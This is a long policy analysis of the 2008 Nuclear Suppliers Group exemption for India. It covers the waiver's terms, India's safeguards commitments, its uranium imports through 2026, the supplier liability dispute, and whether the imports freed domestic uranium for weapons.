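Forecasts about the Group itself varied the most. Two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Ellen Tauscher, wrote that the Group would "vote itself out of existence" by exempting India without conditions. Carter expected grumbling but no collapse. He thought the more likely damage was that other suppliers would make their own exceptions, and his first example was China selling to Pakistan.

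## What the waiver says and what India gave for it

The statement that the Group adopted on 6 September 2008 has five numbered paragraphs, and the third contains the exemption. Paragraph 1 of the official text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists the members' aims, such as averting the further spread of nuclear weapons, and notes "the energy needs of India". It gives no other reason for singling India out, although many other countries also need energy. Paragraph 2 lists seven steps that the Group credits to India. Paragraph 4 concerns consultation with India about future changes to the Guidelines, and paragraph 5 deals only with circulating the text.

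### Seven steps, mostly old ones

In March 2006, India published its own list of most of these steps, sorted by whether it had already taken them. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), usually called the separation plan, lists four new undertakings: to separate civilian plants from military ones, declare the civilian ones, put them under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It lists India's other commitments as "already" fulfilled.

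| Step credited to India in paragraph 2 | Where it stood in September 2008 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian plants and declare them to the IAEA | New, and mostly a promise | India opened eight more of its own reactors in stages, from 2009 |
| Conclude a safeguards agreement | New; approved by the IAEA's board but unsigned | In force from 11 May 2009 |
| Sign an Additional Protocol | New, and only a promise | Signed in May 2009, in force from July 2014 |
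| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | Existing policy | No change needed |
| Run an effective export control system | Largely in place, under a law of May 2005 | No change needed |
| Match the Group's control lists and follow its Guidelines | Lists already matched, by India's account; adherence promised | Letter of adherence on 8 September 2008 |
| Continue the moratorium on tests and work towards a treaty ending production of weapons material | Existing policy | No change needed |

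India's earlier steps had some value to the members, because a government has more to lose by dropping a policy that 45 others have formally noted. But India would probably have continued most of them anyway. The inspections were the main thing it added.

### What suppliers may now sell

The exemption opens with a compromise in which members adopt it "based on" India's commitments but "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Governments can therefore differ on whether the commitments are conditions or background. New Zealand's statement that an Indian nuclear test would void the exemption is one such national position, and no other member has to share it.

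Paragraph 3(a) then allows members to supply trigger-list goods and technology to India "notwithstanding" paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the Guidelines, which contain the 1992 full-scope condition and its exceptions for safety and old contracts. The version of the Guidelines in force at the time was the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007).

By setting aside the whole of 4(a) for India, the Group also dropped its requirement for two assurances that suppliers should obtain from every buyer. First, if the buyer's safeguards agreement ends, it will accept a new one that covers at least the goods it has imported. Second, if the IAEA can no longer inspect and the buyer refuses other forms of checking, it will let the supplier take the goods back. Goff, the New Zealand minister, had wanted a right of return for all suppliers. A supplier can still insist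 on one from India, because 4(e) leaves each government free to add conditions, but it no longer has to.

The exemption covers only goods "for use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". A member may sell fuel for an inspected power station but nothing for an uninspected one. The rest of the Guidelines still applies, so India must promise not to use the goods in explosives and must protect them against theft. The selling government must also be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. Each government judges this for itself, so one that accepted the substitution argument could refuse every Indian order. Paragraph 3(b) makes a matching exemption for dual-use goods.

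Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the Guidelines. In 2008 those paragraphs required suppliers only to "exercise restraint" and to encourage multinational plants instead of national ones. The buyer of an enrichment plant also had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the seller's consent.

At each plenary meeting, members must tell one another which trigger-list transfers to India they have approved. Because the notice comes after approval, nobody can use it to stop a sale. Sharing information about their bilateral agreements with India is optional.

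Under paragraph 4, the Group's chair discusses rule changes with India and reports back, but India has no vote on the rules it has promised to follow. According to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008), the final text replaced the draft's "participation" with "consultations".

### What the members left out

The waiver mentions nuclear testing only in paragraph 2, where it refers to India's moratorium. If India ends the moratorium, nuclear exports to India do not stop automatically, but any member can call for consultations, and all the members will then meet and act under paragraph 16 of the Guidelines.

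India also accepted no limit on its production of plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. It expressed only a "readiness to work with others" towards a treaty on the subject. After the 1998 tests, the Security Council had called on India and Pakistan to stop producing such material.

The exemption has no expiry date. Because the group works by consensus, every member would have to agree to end the exemption, including those with contracts in India. If the members had set an end date, India's supporters would have needed consensus to renew it, and New Zealand or Ireland could have held out for better terms.

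The members also set no criteria that another state could try to meet. The text names India throughout, and a government that took all seven steps would still have to ask the Group for its own exemption. This kept the exemption narrow but also meant the members never had to say which of India's qualities justified it.

### The plants India opened and the ones it kept closed

In the separation plan, India offered inspectors 14 of the 22 thermal power reactors it had in operation or under construction. The 22 exclude fast breeders, which are designed to make more plutonium than they consume. Six of the 14 needed no new concession, because inspectors already visited four of them and the two Russian reactors at Kudankulam were also due for safeguards. The other eight were Indian-built heavy-water reactors of 220 megawatts each.

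Rood told Congress that the inspected share of reactor capacity would rise from 19 to 65 per cent, repeating the plan's figures. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power* (2014) gives the combined capacity of the eight reactors left out as about 2,350 megawatts. If that is 35 per cent of the total, all the reactors together have about 6,700 megawatts, and the eight newly offered ones account for roughly 26 per cent of it. Most of the 65 per cent therefore came from imported reactors that inspectors would have visited anyway.

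India chose which plants to list as civilian, a choice its separation plan calls "solely an Indian determination", and it alone decides which future reactors count as civilian. The separation depends partly on location, because India kept a plant off the list if it stood in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the plant itself did no military work. Some of the reactors left off the list also supply electricity to the public grid.

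Some entries on India's civilian list were padding. Nine were research institutions, including a mathematics institute and a cancer hospital, that India itself called "safeguards-irrelevant". India also designated three heavy-water plants as civilian but said they did not need safeguards. It did agree to close CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion, and shut it down at the end of 2010.

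India kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants, nearly all its reprocessing plants, its naval programme, the Dhruva research reactor and two fast breeders at Kalpakkam. It accepted inspection of the Tarapur reprocessing plant only in "campaign" mode, which means inspectors come when the plant is processing safeguarded fuel. India said it excluded the breeders because they were still at the research stage. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the larger breeder could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if it ran at three-quarters of capacity. It estimates that the eight power reactors closed to inspectors could make about 1,250 kilograms a year of reactor-grade plutonium, which is less convenient for weapons.

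These are estimates of what the plants could make and do not show that India uses the plutonium for bombs, but India did want the option. In 2006 a journalist asked Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether the two military research reactors could meet India's strategic plutonium needs or whether civilian reactors were needed too. Kakodkar answered that India needed more plutonium, and that it would come "not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors".

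### Inspection by list

India's safeguards agreement applies to items on a list, which was empty when the IAEA published the *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). India decides which plants to add "on the basis of its sole determination", and safeguards apply from the day the IAEA receives India's notice. They also cover imported fuel and equipment, plutonium made with them, and any other plant while it holds such material. The IAEA must not interfere with anything India has developed independently.

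A state with full-scope safeguards has no such choice. Inspectors there can check whether all of the country's nuclear material is accounted for, while in India they can only say whether the listed items have been misused.

Once a plant is on the list, though, India can remove it only if the IAEA agrees that the plant is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

One sentence in the preamble casts some doubt on this by allowing India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. India never defined the phrase, and Kakodkar described the measures as "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that India would remove reactors from inspection after a cut-off, as it had threatened to do at Tarapur. ElBaradei replied that the specific rules on ending safeguards override the preamble, and the State Department told Congress that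 India regarded the safeguards as permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The wording of the agreement supports ElBaradei. Still, India had insisted on the phrase and could cite it in a dispute.

The Additional Protocol was a much smaller concession than its name suggests. *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* (Crail, 2009) reported that India sent the IAEA a list of the provisions it would accept, and the agency drafted the protocol from that list. Other states report on research, imports and uranium mining under their protocols, but India agreed to report only on exports. It also left out the provisions that allow inspectors to visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples there. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 30 reporting duties in the standard text and finds only one that was new for India, on large exports of uranium and thorium. An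 American ambassador wrote in a 2009 cable that India's draft was weaker than the Russian and Chinese protocols.

India's position is partly defensible. The IAEA designed the protocol to detect secret nuclear work in states that have promised to declare everything, and India had made no such promise. It would be odd to search for undeclared plants in a country that openly keeps some plants closed to inspectors. However, the United States also has a military programme, and it accepted most of the standard text with an exemption for national security. India could have done the same. The Group had credited India with promising to sign a protocol but had not specified what the protocol should contain.

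### One fuel shipment under three sets of rules

Suppose in 2007 a company in a member state wants to sell natural uranium fuel for an Indian-built heavy-water reactor. Paragraph 4(a) blocks the sale because India lacks full-scope safeguards. The safety exception, which Russia used for Tarapur, does not apply because inspectors have no access to this reactor. The sale is also not covered by a contract from before April 1992. The seller's government should refuse a licence, and India has to run the reactor on its own uranium.

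By late 2009 the same sale is possible if India puts the reactor on its list. India promises the seller not to use the fuel in explosives, and it notifies the IAEA within four weeks of the fuel's arrival. Inspectors then follow the fuel and the plutonium that forms in it. The seller's government reports its approval at the Group's next plenary. But if the reactor would otherwise have burned Indian uranium, each imported tonne frees a tonne of Indian uranium for a reactor that inspectors cannot enter.

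Now suppose the buyer is Argentina, which has joined the NPT. Its full-scope agreement satisfies 4(a), so the sale needs no exemption, and the seller has no special duty to report it to the Group. Importing fuel could still free Argentine uranium for another reactor, but inspectors could visit that reactor too. Argentina also has to give the two assurances that the Group no longer requires from India, one about replacement safeguards and one about the return of goods. On this point, the rules are stricter for the country that joined the treaty. The practical difference may be small, because India's agreement with the IAEA is hard to end.

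### What would happen if India tested

Suppose next that India tests a bomb made entirely from its own plutonium.

Any member of the Group could call a meeting. Paragraph 16 of the Guidelines names the explosion of a nuclear device as a case for prompt consultation. During the talks, each supplier should consider suspending its own sales. It should also avoid undermining measures that others might take. Russia, for example, should not replace fuel that France had withheld. The members should then "agree on an appropriate response", which could include ending nuclear trade with India. If any member refused to agree, there would be no joint response, and each government would decide alone.

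India could also argue that it had broken no promise to its suppliers. It would have used none of their goods in the bomb, and it had always called its moratorium on nuclear testing voluntary. The argument could not stop the group from meeting, but it would give a reluctant member a reason to oppose penalties.

American law is much stricter. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state to stop if the president determines that it has exploded a nuclear device after 10 March 1978. The Hyde Act excused India's 1998 tests but not later ones. The president could waive the cut-off on the same grounds as for waiving the 1978 full-scope condition, and Congress would again have sixty days of session to object. If American supplies did stop, the 2008 law approving the agreement makes it US policy to try to stop other countries' sales as well.

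The 123 agreement between the two governments does not mention nuclear testing. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), either side can end the agreement by giving a year's written notice and its reasons. The two governments must first consult and consider whether the cause was a "changed security environment" or a response to "similar actions by other States". India would surely cite this language if it had tested after Pakistan or China. The language would not bind the United States, which could stop cooperating as soon as it concluded that the talks had failed, without waiting out the year.

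The United States could then demand its fuel and equipment back, along with any plutonium made from them. It would have to give notice before the agreement expired, pay India the fair market value and the cost of removal, and consider India's need to keep its reactors running. Both governments acknowledge in the agreement that using this right would have "profound implications" for their relations, so a president would probably hesitate. Anything left in India would stay under safeguards.

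The agreement also contains American promises about fuel, which the two governments read differently. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two countries would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. Shyam Saran, an Indian diplomat who had worked on the deal, said in February 2008 that India was entitled to a lifetime reserve. In the written answers that Berman released, the State Department said more narrowly that the promises covered only disruptions that were not India's fault. The agreement contains no such exclusion, and it says that the clauses on ending cooperation are not meant to reduce India's rights under the fuel promises.

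Russia also agreed to keep supplying India with fuel even if the agreement between them, initialled in December 2009, ended, according to the Congressional Research Service. An Indian nuclear test would therefore probably end American sales, at least for a time, but India's reactors might well keep running on fuel from Russia or from a reserve. The Group's critics had wanted a collective rule to prevent that.

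### The 2011 rule and the "clean" waiver

In June 2011 the Group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing. The new text, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), replaced the general call for restraint with a list of criteria. Suppliers should not sell either technology to a state unless it is an NPT party in full compliance with the treaty, has full-scope safeguards, follows the Guidelines and has a clean record with the IAEA, among other criteria. India followed the Guidelines but could not join the NPT or accept full-scope safeguards without giving up its weapons.

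India objected at once. S. M. Krishna, the foreign minister, told parliament that August that the 2008 exemption gave India a "special status" and that the Group had granted the exemption knowing India was outside the NPT. Domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011) reports that Krishna called the exemption "clean" because members had agreed to transfer all technologies that their national laws allowed. On this view, the Group was using a general rule to take back part of what it had given India three years earlier.

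The text of the exemption supports the Group's position. Sales of sensitive technology to India "remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the Guidelines", which the members later rewrote. India could argue that this meant the 2008 version of those paragraphs, but the wording suggests that the drafters expected the rules to change. They cited a numbered revision when they set aside the full-scope condition, but required sales to comply with the rest of the Guidelines "as revised". India also had some warning, because Rice had promised Congress that she would seek such a ban, and several members had accepted the exemption partly because they expected one.

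India's complaint about status is stronger. India had agreed to follow the Guidelines, and the members then added a condition that disqualified it for a reason they had set aside in 2008. India probably lost little in practice, since it already had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants. France's agreement with India did not include the transfer of either technology, and the United States would have had to amend its agreement before selling them.

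The new rule also did not change what India had gained on spent fuel. In the 123 agreement, the United States had agreed in principle to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel, something it had refused for decades at Tarapur. India first had to build a new safeguarded plant to do it. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, pointed out that this would take years, so the spent fuel that had been piling up at Tarapur for nearly four decades would stay there for the time being.

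### Did the waiver break the NPT?

Nothing in the treaty explicitly bans nuclear trade with states that have not joined it. Sales under the exemption comply with Article III.2 on the narrow reading that the main exporters had followed since the 1970s, but not on the broader reading, which requires inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. The narrow reading is more convincing, because the Group would hardly have argued for twenty years over such a rule if the treaty had already imposed it.

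The 1995 decision of the NPT's members is a more serious obstacle, because it covered new supply arrangements, and the agreements that France, Russia and the United States signed with India in 2008 were new. Although the decision did not amend the treaty, a lawyer could use it as evidence of what Article III means, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later agreements among the parties can guide interpretation. However, the decision was about what suppliers "should" require, which sounds more like policy than an interpretation of an existing duty. In 2010 the members urged one another to keep their exports "in full conformity" with Article III, but this did not settle which reading was right.

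Article I of the NPT raises a separate problem because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist "in any way" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, and India is legally one. This duty falls only on the five recognised nuclear powers, so it could apply to American, French or Russian fuel but not to uranium from Canada or Kazakhstan. The US Congress required the president to certify that the agreement with India was consistent with Article I. Bush did so on 20 October 2008, but the accompanying memorandum did not explain the reasoning.

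The case for a breach of Article I depends on the substitution argument, that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for weapons, because the imported fuel stays under safeguards and the 123 agreement forbids any military use. But almost any trade frees some of the buyer's resources for other purposes. If that counted as assistance, the item-specific sales of the 1970s and 1980s would also have been illegal, and few governments argued that at the time. The waiver is therefore easier to condemn as a breach of a political commitment made in 1995 than as a violation of the treaty. The Article I case would be stronger if India's weapons programme had actually used the uranium that imports freed.

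## What the waiver changed in India

India began importing uranium within months of the waiver. The French company AREVA signed a contract for 300 tonnes on 17 December 2008 and delivered the first 60 tonnes by the end of the following March. India badly needed the fuel. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from the American government laboratory PNNL, describes how output from India's heavy-water reactors had kept falling because domestic mines could not supply enough uranium. An Indian official told the BBC in 2005, "The truth is we were desperate," as quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus.

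### Who sold India uranium

The Department of Atomic Energy has reported India's uranium imports in a series of answers to parliament, from *Supply of Uranium* (2012) to *Uranium Imports* (2025). The table combines their figures, in tonnes, by Indian financial year (April to March).

| Year | France | Russia | Kazakhstan | Canada | Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 60 | – | – | – | – |
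| 2009–10 | 239 | 209 | – | – | – |
| 2010–11 | – | 180 | 600 | – | – |
| 2011–12 | – | 296 | 350 | – | – |
| 2012–13 | – | 296 | 403 | – | – |
| 2013–14 | – | 296 | 460 | – | – |
| 2014–15 | – | 297 | 283 | – | – |
| 2015–16 | – | 346 | – | 251 | – |
| 2016–18 (two years) | – | 187 | 3,414 | 2,223 | – |
| 2018–19 | – | – | 2,058 | 987 | – |
| 2019–20 | – | 57 | 1,500 | 1,001 | – |
| 2020–21 | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
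| 2021–23 (two years) | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2023–24 | – | – | – | – | 350 |
| 2024–25 | – | – | – | – | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 2,163 | 10,067 | 5,462 | 600 |

The table treats 2016 to 2018 as one period because two answers titled *Shortage of Nuclear Fuel*, from January and December 2018, assign a large Kazakh delivery to different years. The official total in Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25* is about 250 tonnes higher than the sum of these figures. The yearly answers also seem to leave out the fuel Russia supplies for its own reactors at Kudankulam.

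Kazakhstan supplied more than half of the uranium in the table, and Canada, which had suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, supplied nearly a third. None of it came from the United States, which had done the most to get the waiver.

India bought far more uranium than its reactors used. In 2026 it had twelve heavy-water reactors open to inspectors, nine of about 220 megawatts and three of 700. At the fuel rates in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Uranium as Fuel for Nuclear Reactors* (2022), the twelve need about 690 tonnes of uranium a year. Even if they had needed that much every year since 2009, India would have had more than 7,000 tonnes left in 2025. They needed much less, because the first of the three large reactors reached the grid only in January 2021. The department confirms that it keeps a reserve but does not give the reserve's size.

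The reserve weakens the threat of a cut-off. If every supplier stopped selling after an Indian nuclear test, the inspected heavy-water reactors could probably keep running for a decade. Kudankulam would be more exposed because it depends on Russian fuel.

India has nevertheless kept buying uranium. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate, containing about 8,500 tonnes of uranium, between 2027 and 2035. In 2025 the department estimated that inspected heavy-water reactors, including planned ones, would need about 9,000 tonnes of imports by 2033.

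### More electricity, but far less than planned

The uranium shortage eased quickly. India's nuclear plants ran at 61 per cent of capacity in 2009–10 and 79 per cent in 2011–12, and the government told parliament that the lack of fuel had been reducing their output and profits. Domestic mining also expanded, so imports were not the only reason for the recovery.

Nuclear electricity from imported fuel rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25, according to government figures in Daily Excelsior. Not all of that increase depended on the waiver. Russia could supply the two reactors at Kudankulam under the 1988 agreement, and they would produce about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 90 per cent of capacity.

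India had 3,310 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2006 and 8,780 in 2026. Nuclear power still provides only about 3 per cent of its electricity, so Ashton Carter's prediction that the share would stay in single digits was right. In 2009 India's target was 60,000 megawatts by 2032, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. In December 2011 the government told parliament that 27,500 by 2032 was more realistic, with 14,600 by 2020–21. India now plans to have 22,000 megawatts by 2032 and 100,000 by 2047, according to the New Delhi research centre CAPSS (2026).

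### Why only Russia built reactors

By August 2026 no foreign reactor that needed the waiver was producing electricity in India. The only large foreign reactors to have started up since 2008, the first two at Kudankulam, did not need it. Russia signed an agreement in December 2008 to build more, and by 2022 it was building four at Kudankulam, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022), while France and the United States were building none in India.

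Both had seemed close to a sale. AREVA signed a memorandum in February 2009 for up to six reactors and a framework agreement in December 2010 for the first two. India chose sites for American reactors in October 2009, and in June 2012 the American company Westinghouse agreed to negotiate a contract for preliminary work.

The main obstacle was a law on accident liability that India's parliament passed in August 2010. In most countries with nuclear power, only the company that operates a reactor pays for damage from an accident. The Indian law also exposed the reactor's suppliers to claims. India had reason to be wary of exempting foreign companies from liability, because a gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984. But a serious reactor accident could cost more than a supplier is worth, so a company that could not cap its liability had a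 strong reason not to sell.

India tried to reassure the suppliers without repealing the clause. In October 2010 it signed an international convention on compensation for nuclear accidents, and in 2011 it issued regulations under the new law. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that many observers thought the law conflicted with the convention, and American officials said their concerns remained. India ratified the convention in 2016 but kept the clause.

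France and Russia had similar objections, so the law alone does not explain why Russia went ahead. The State Department had noted in 2008 that many foreign nuclear companies had liability protection from their own governments, which American companies lacked. That may help explain why Russia's state-owned industry could accept the risk. However, AREVA was also mostly state-owned, and its project stalled.

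Price and the companies' financial troubles probably mattered too. India's 2008 promise to buy American reactors was conditional on terms that would allow a "viable tariff" for the electricity. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and AREVA sold its reactor business to the French utility EDF after heavy losses. Without reactor sales, most of the American jobs Rice had forecast could not have appeared.

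In December 2025 India passed the SHANTI Act, a nuclear energy law that addresses the suppliers' complaint by capping their liability. It also ends the state monopoly on nuclear power plants by letting private Indian companies and joint ventures build, own and operate them. The government keeps control of enrichment, spent fuel and heavy-water production. A separate budget measure exempts imports for nuclear power projects from customs duty until 2035. Oak (2026), in *Union Budget and SHANTI Act 2026*, expects both measures to encourage foreign cooperation.

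The government published draft rules under the Act on 14 August 2026. Business Standard's *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology* (2026) reports that a company could get approval in principle to engage a reactor vendor, secure land and start preliminary work before applying for a full licence. The rules would admit foreign designs with a proven record, and regulators would check each stage and could halt construction. This removes much of the legal excuse for not selling, so the next few years should show how much of the delay was due to liability.

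### Australia's twelve-year delay

Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in September 2014, and it came into force in November 2015. But an Australian parliamentary committee recommended selling no uranium until India had met conditions on its nuclear regulator, routine inspections and plans for closing old reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). The two governments did not complete the administrative arrangement required for exports until 9 July 2026.

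*Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate* (Graham-McLay, 2026) attributes the delay to concern that India might use the uranium for weapons. *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (The Week, 2026) instead points to Australian concerns about India's nuclear laws, which the SHANTI Act eased. Both could be true, since the committee's conditions covered regulation as well as inspection. The Act came seven months before the arrangement, which fits The Week's explanation.

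Suppliers had also argued with India about how closely they could track their uranium after delivery. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2015 that a supplier government that treated such controls as an inconvenience was signalling that it hardly mattered whether its exports contributed to weapons. Countries usually settle these accounting rules in an administrative arrangement, so the dispute may have contributed to the delay.

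India lost little by waiting for Australian uranium, because Kazakhstan and Canada were selling it more uranium than it could use. Australia could withhold its own uranium from India for a decade, but it had little power to change Indian policy while others were selling. By late August 2026, Australia and India had announced no contract or volume.

### What inspectors can now visit

In 2006 inspectors had access to four of India's 15 operating power reactors. By April 2026 they had access to 16 of 24, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*. Reactors are the fairest thing to count because India's civilian list also includes research institutes with nothing to inspect.

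The 16 inspected reactors have a combined capacity of 6,380 megawatts, or 73 per cent of the total. That is broadly in line with Rood's forecast to Congress of 65 per cent by 2014 and perhaps 80 per cent later. About 2,500 of the 6,380 megawatts come from imported reactors that inspectors would have visited even without the waiver. The remaining 3,900, roughly, come from the eight Indian-built reactors that India promised to open to inspection and three new 700-megawatt reactors.

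India alone decides which of its future plants are civilian, so it could have kept the three new reactors closed to inspectors. But it could then have fuelled them only with uranium from its own mines. The waiver gave India a practical reason to classify new power reactors as civilian, and so far it has done so.

Eight of India's power reactors remain closed to inspectors, the same number as in the 2006 separation plan. Wadhwa (2026) notes that its enrichment work is also still uninspected. Wadhwa discusses how India might make more highly enriched fuel for advanced reactors, and treats whether to do so under safeguards as the first decision India has to make. The waiver did nothing to settle that question and gave India little reason to move existing enrichment plants to the civilian side.

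### The other promises

India has conducted no nuclear test since May 1998. Its moratorium was already ten years old when the Group adopted the waiver, so the lack of tests since then does not prove that the waiver restrained it. India had openly asserted its right to test, but a test would have put its new fuel supplies at risk, particularly before it had built up a reserve. The waiver therefore probably gave India more to lose by testing for some years, contrary to the Stimson Center's forecast that guaranteed fuel would make a test more likely.

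India has also kept its export rules aligned with those of other suppliers. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three export control groups, one for missiles, one for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and one for chemical and biological materials. World Nuclear News, an industry publication, calls India's non-proliferation record "impeccable". That is generous given how India used the Canadian reactor in 1974, but India has not produced anything like A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

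India's promise to work towards a treaty ending the production of material for nuclear weapons has had no practical effect. Governments have not begun negotiating the treaty, largely because Pakistan has blocked the talks. India has therefore been able to support it while still producing plutonium for weapons.

### A uranium budget

Critics of the waiver warned that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, a former security adviser to the Indian government, had openly recommended this in December 2005. He wrote that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for making weapon-grade plutonium.

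Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, a team of Indian and Pakistani physicists, calculated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) that India needed about 475 tonnes of its own uranium a year: 430 for power reactors, 35 for the two reactors that made weapons plutonium and 10 for enrichment. India mined less than 300 tonnes a year and covered the gap from old stocks, which the team expected to run out by 2007.

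The study then covers the years after 2014, by which time India was to have opened all eight promised reactors to inspection. The table gives the budget in tonnes of natural uranium a year. The figures with imports follow the study. The column without imports assumes the same needs, but with India fuelling everything from its own mines.

| | With imports | Without imports |
|---|---|---|
| Mined in India, including a planned new mine | 450 to 500 | 450 to 500 |
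| Needed by heavy-water reactors open to inspectors | 0 (imported fuel) | 300 |
| Needed by the eight power reactors closed to inspectors | 338 | 338 |
| Needed for weapons plutonium and enrichment | about 40 | about 40 |
| Balance | 75 to 125 left over | 180 to 230 short |

Imports therefore make a difference of about 300 tonnes a year. The rates that India's Department of Atomic Energy published in 2022 give a similar figure, about 320 tonnes a year for the eight newly opened reactors.

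The budget also complicates the argument, because the weapons programme needed only about 40 tonnes, much less than India was already mining. If the shortage had continued, India could have sustained the existing programme without imports by supplying its weapons reactors first and producing less electricity. Imports mattered more if India wanted to expand the programme without losing electricity.

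The surplus also depends on the new mine. With imports but no increase in mining, India would have been about 80 tonnes short. The mine assumed in the study, in Nalgonda district, was still only planned in 2022, but India had by then opened another at Tummalapalle in Andhra Pradesh. The department reports its mines' output in tonnes of ore, so its figures don't show how much uranium they yield.

STRIVE, an Indian research organisation, puts India's uranium requirement in 2025 at 1,884 tonnes and says imports meet about 70 per cent of it, which leaves some 565 tonnes from domestic sources. The closed power reactors need about 410 tonnes at the department's rates, and the weapons programme would need perhaps another 40. This very rough update leaves India with a little over 100 tonnes a year to spare, which is within the range the study predicted. But a small error in the 70 per cent figure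 would remove the surplus or double it.

### Did India use the room it gained?

India divided its fuel as the critics expected. The department confirmed in 2022 that reactors outside IAEA safeguards run on uranium from Indian mines, while the inspected heavy-water reactors use imports. But the uninspected power reactors also supply the public grid, and they had been short of fuel too. Some of the domestic uranium freed by imports, and possibly most of it, may have gone to generating more electricity there.

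In a July 2006 draft of the study, Mian and colleagues estimated that India could raise its production of weapon-grade plutonium from about 7 weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50. Some of the power reactors closed to inspection could supply 60 to 100 kilograms a year, or 12 to 20 weapons' worth at 5 kilograms each. This part of the increase depended on domestic uranium. The largest part would come from the breeder reactor at Kalpakkam.

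Current estimates show no increase on that scale. The study put India's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 500 kilograms in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* now puts it at about 700 kilograms, plus or minus 160. If India had started using its power reactors as the draft described in 2014, they alone would have added at least 600 kilograms within ten years.

However, the Panel bases its estimate on CIRUS and Dhruva, the two research reactors known to have made weapon-grade plutonium. If India had also secretly used a power reactor, the estimate might not include that plutonium. Inspectors cannot check, because such reactors are closed to them. The figures are therefore better evidence that nobody outside India has detected a large increase than that no large increase has occurred.

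Warhead estimates suggest the same conclusion but have a similar limitation, since analysts base them partly on plutonium estimates. The 2006 study cited a figure of 40 to 50 Indian warheads and a report that India planned to have 300 to 400 within ten years. The Stockholm institute SIPRI put the arsenal at about 180 at the start of 2025. That is an average increase of about seven a year, which India could have managed with the production it already had in 2006.

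The Panel also estimates that India has separated 9.9 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, with an uncertainty of more than 5 tonnes, from the spent fuel of uninspected power reactors. India says the plutonium is for breeder reactor fuel. Some of it predates the waiver, but uranium imports may have helped India produce more by letting the uninspected reactors run at higher output.

*Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal* (Jaffer 2019), written for a research institute in Islamabad, argues that India's military programme is benefiting from the trade. There is good evidence that the programme could benefit, because imports leave India with more uranium for the closed reactors than it would otherwise have. But the available estimates do not show that India has used the extra uranium to build more bombs.

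### The breeder at Kalpakkam

The 500-megawatt breeder at Kalpakkam first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to PIB's *India-Australia Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), an Indian government background note. The reactor's expected completion date in the 2006 study was 2010. Most of the study's projected increase in weapons material depended on this reactor, so the forecast could not have come true before 2026, whatever India intended.

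The government's note presents the breeder as a source of electricity and future fuel and does not mention whether it is under safeguards. When India left the reactor off its civilian list in 2006, the official reason was that breeders were still at the research stage. But Kakodkar, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in an interview that February that the programme had to stay off the list both for energy security and to maintain India's "minimum credible deterrent".

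Starting the breeder reactor does not show that India is making bomb material there. The reactor may take years to reach full power, and India would have to choose to use its plutonium for weapons. India could also have built it without the waiver, since it designed the plant itself and runs it on plutonium from its own reactors. But suppliers had the most leverage between 2005 and 2008, when India wanted something from them. They agreed to trade without requiring India to open the reactor to inspection, and they have no obvious way to revisit that decision now.

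### India without the waiver

Nobody can know what India would have done if the Group had refused. The most likely immediate result would have been less electricity, since the weapons programme needed so little uranium. India might have opened new mines faster, despite local opposition and poor ore, or persuaded Russia to find another exception. Either step would have reduced the effect of a refusal.

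The effect on inspection is easier to judge. India had kept its own power reactors closed to inspectors through more than thirty years of restrictions, and had no reason to open them without getting fuel in return. It is therefore reasonable to credit the waiver with opening the eight reactors to inspection, and probably the three new ones. It is less clear how much this helps non-proliferation, because inspectors are now watching the part of the programme that India had decided it did not need for weapons.

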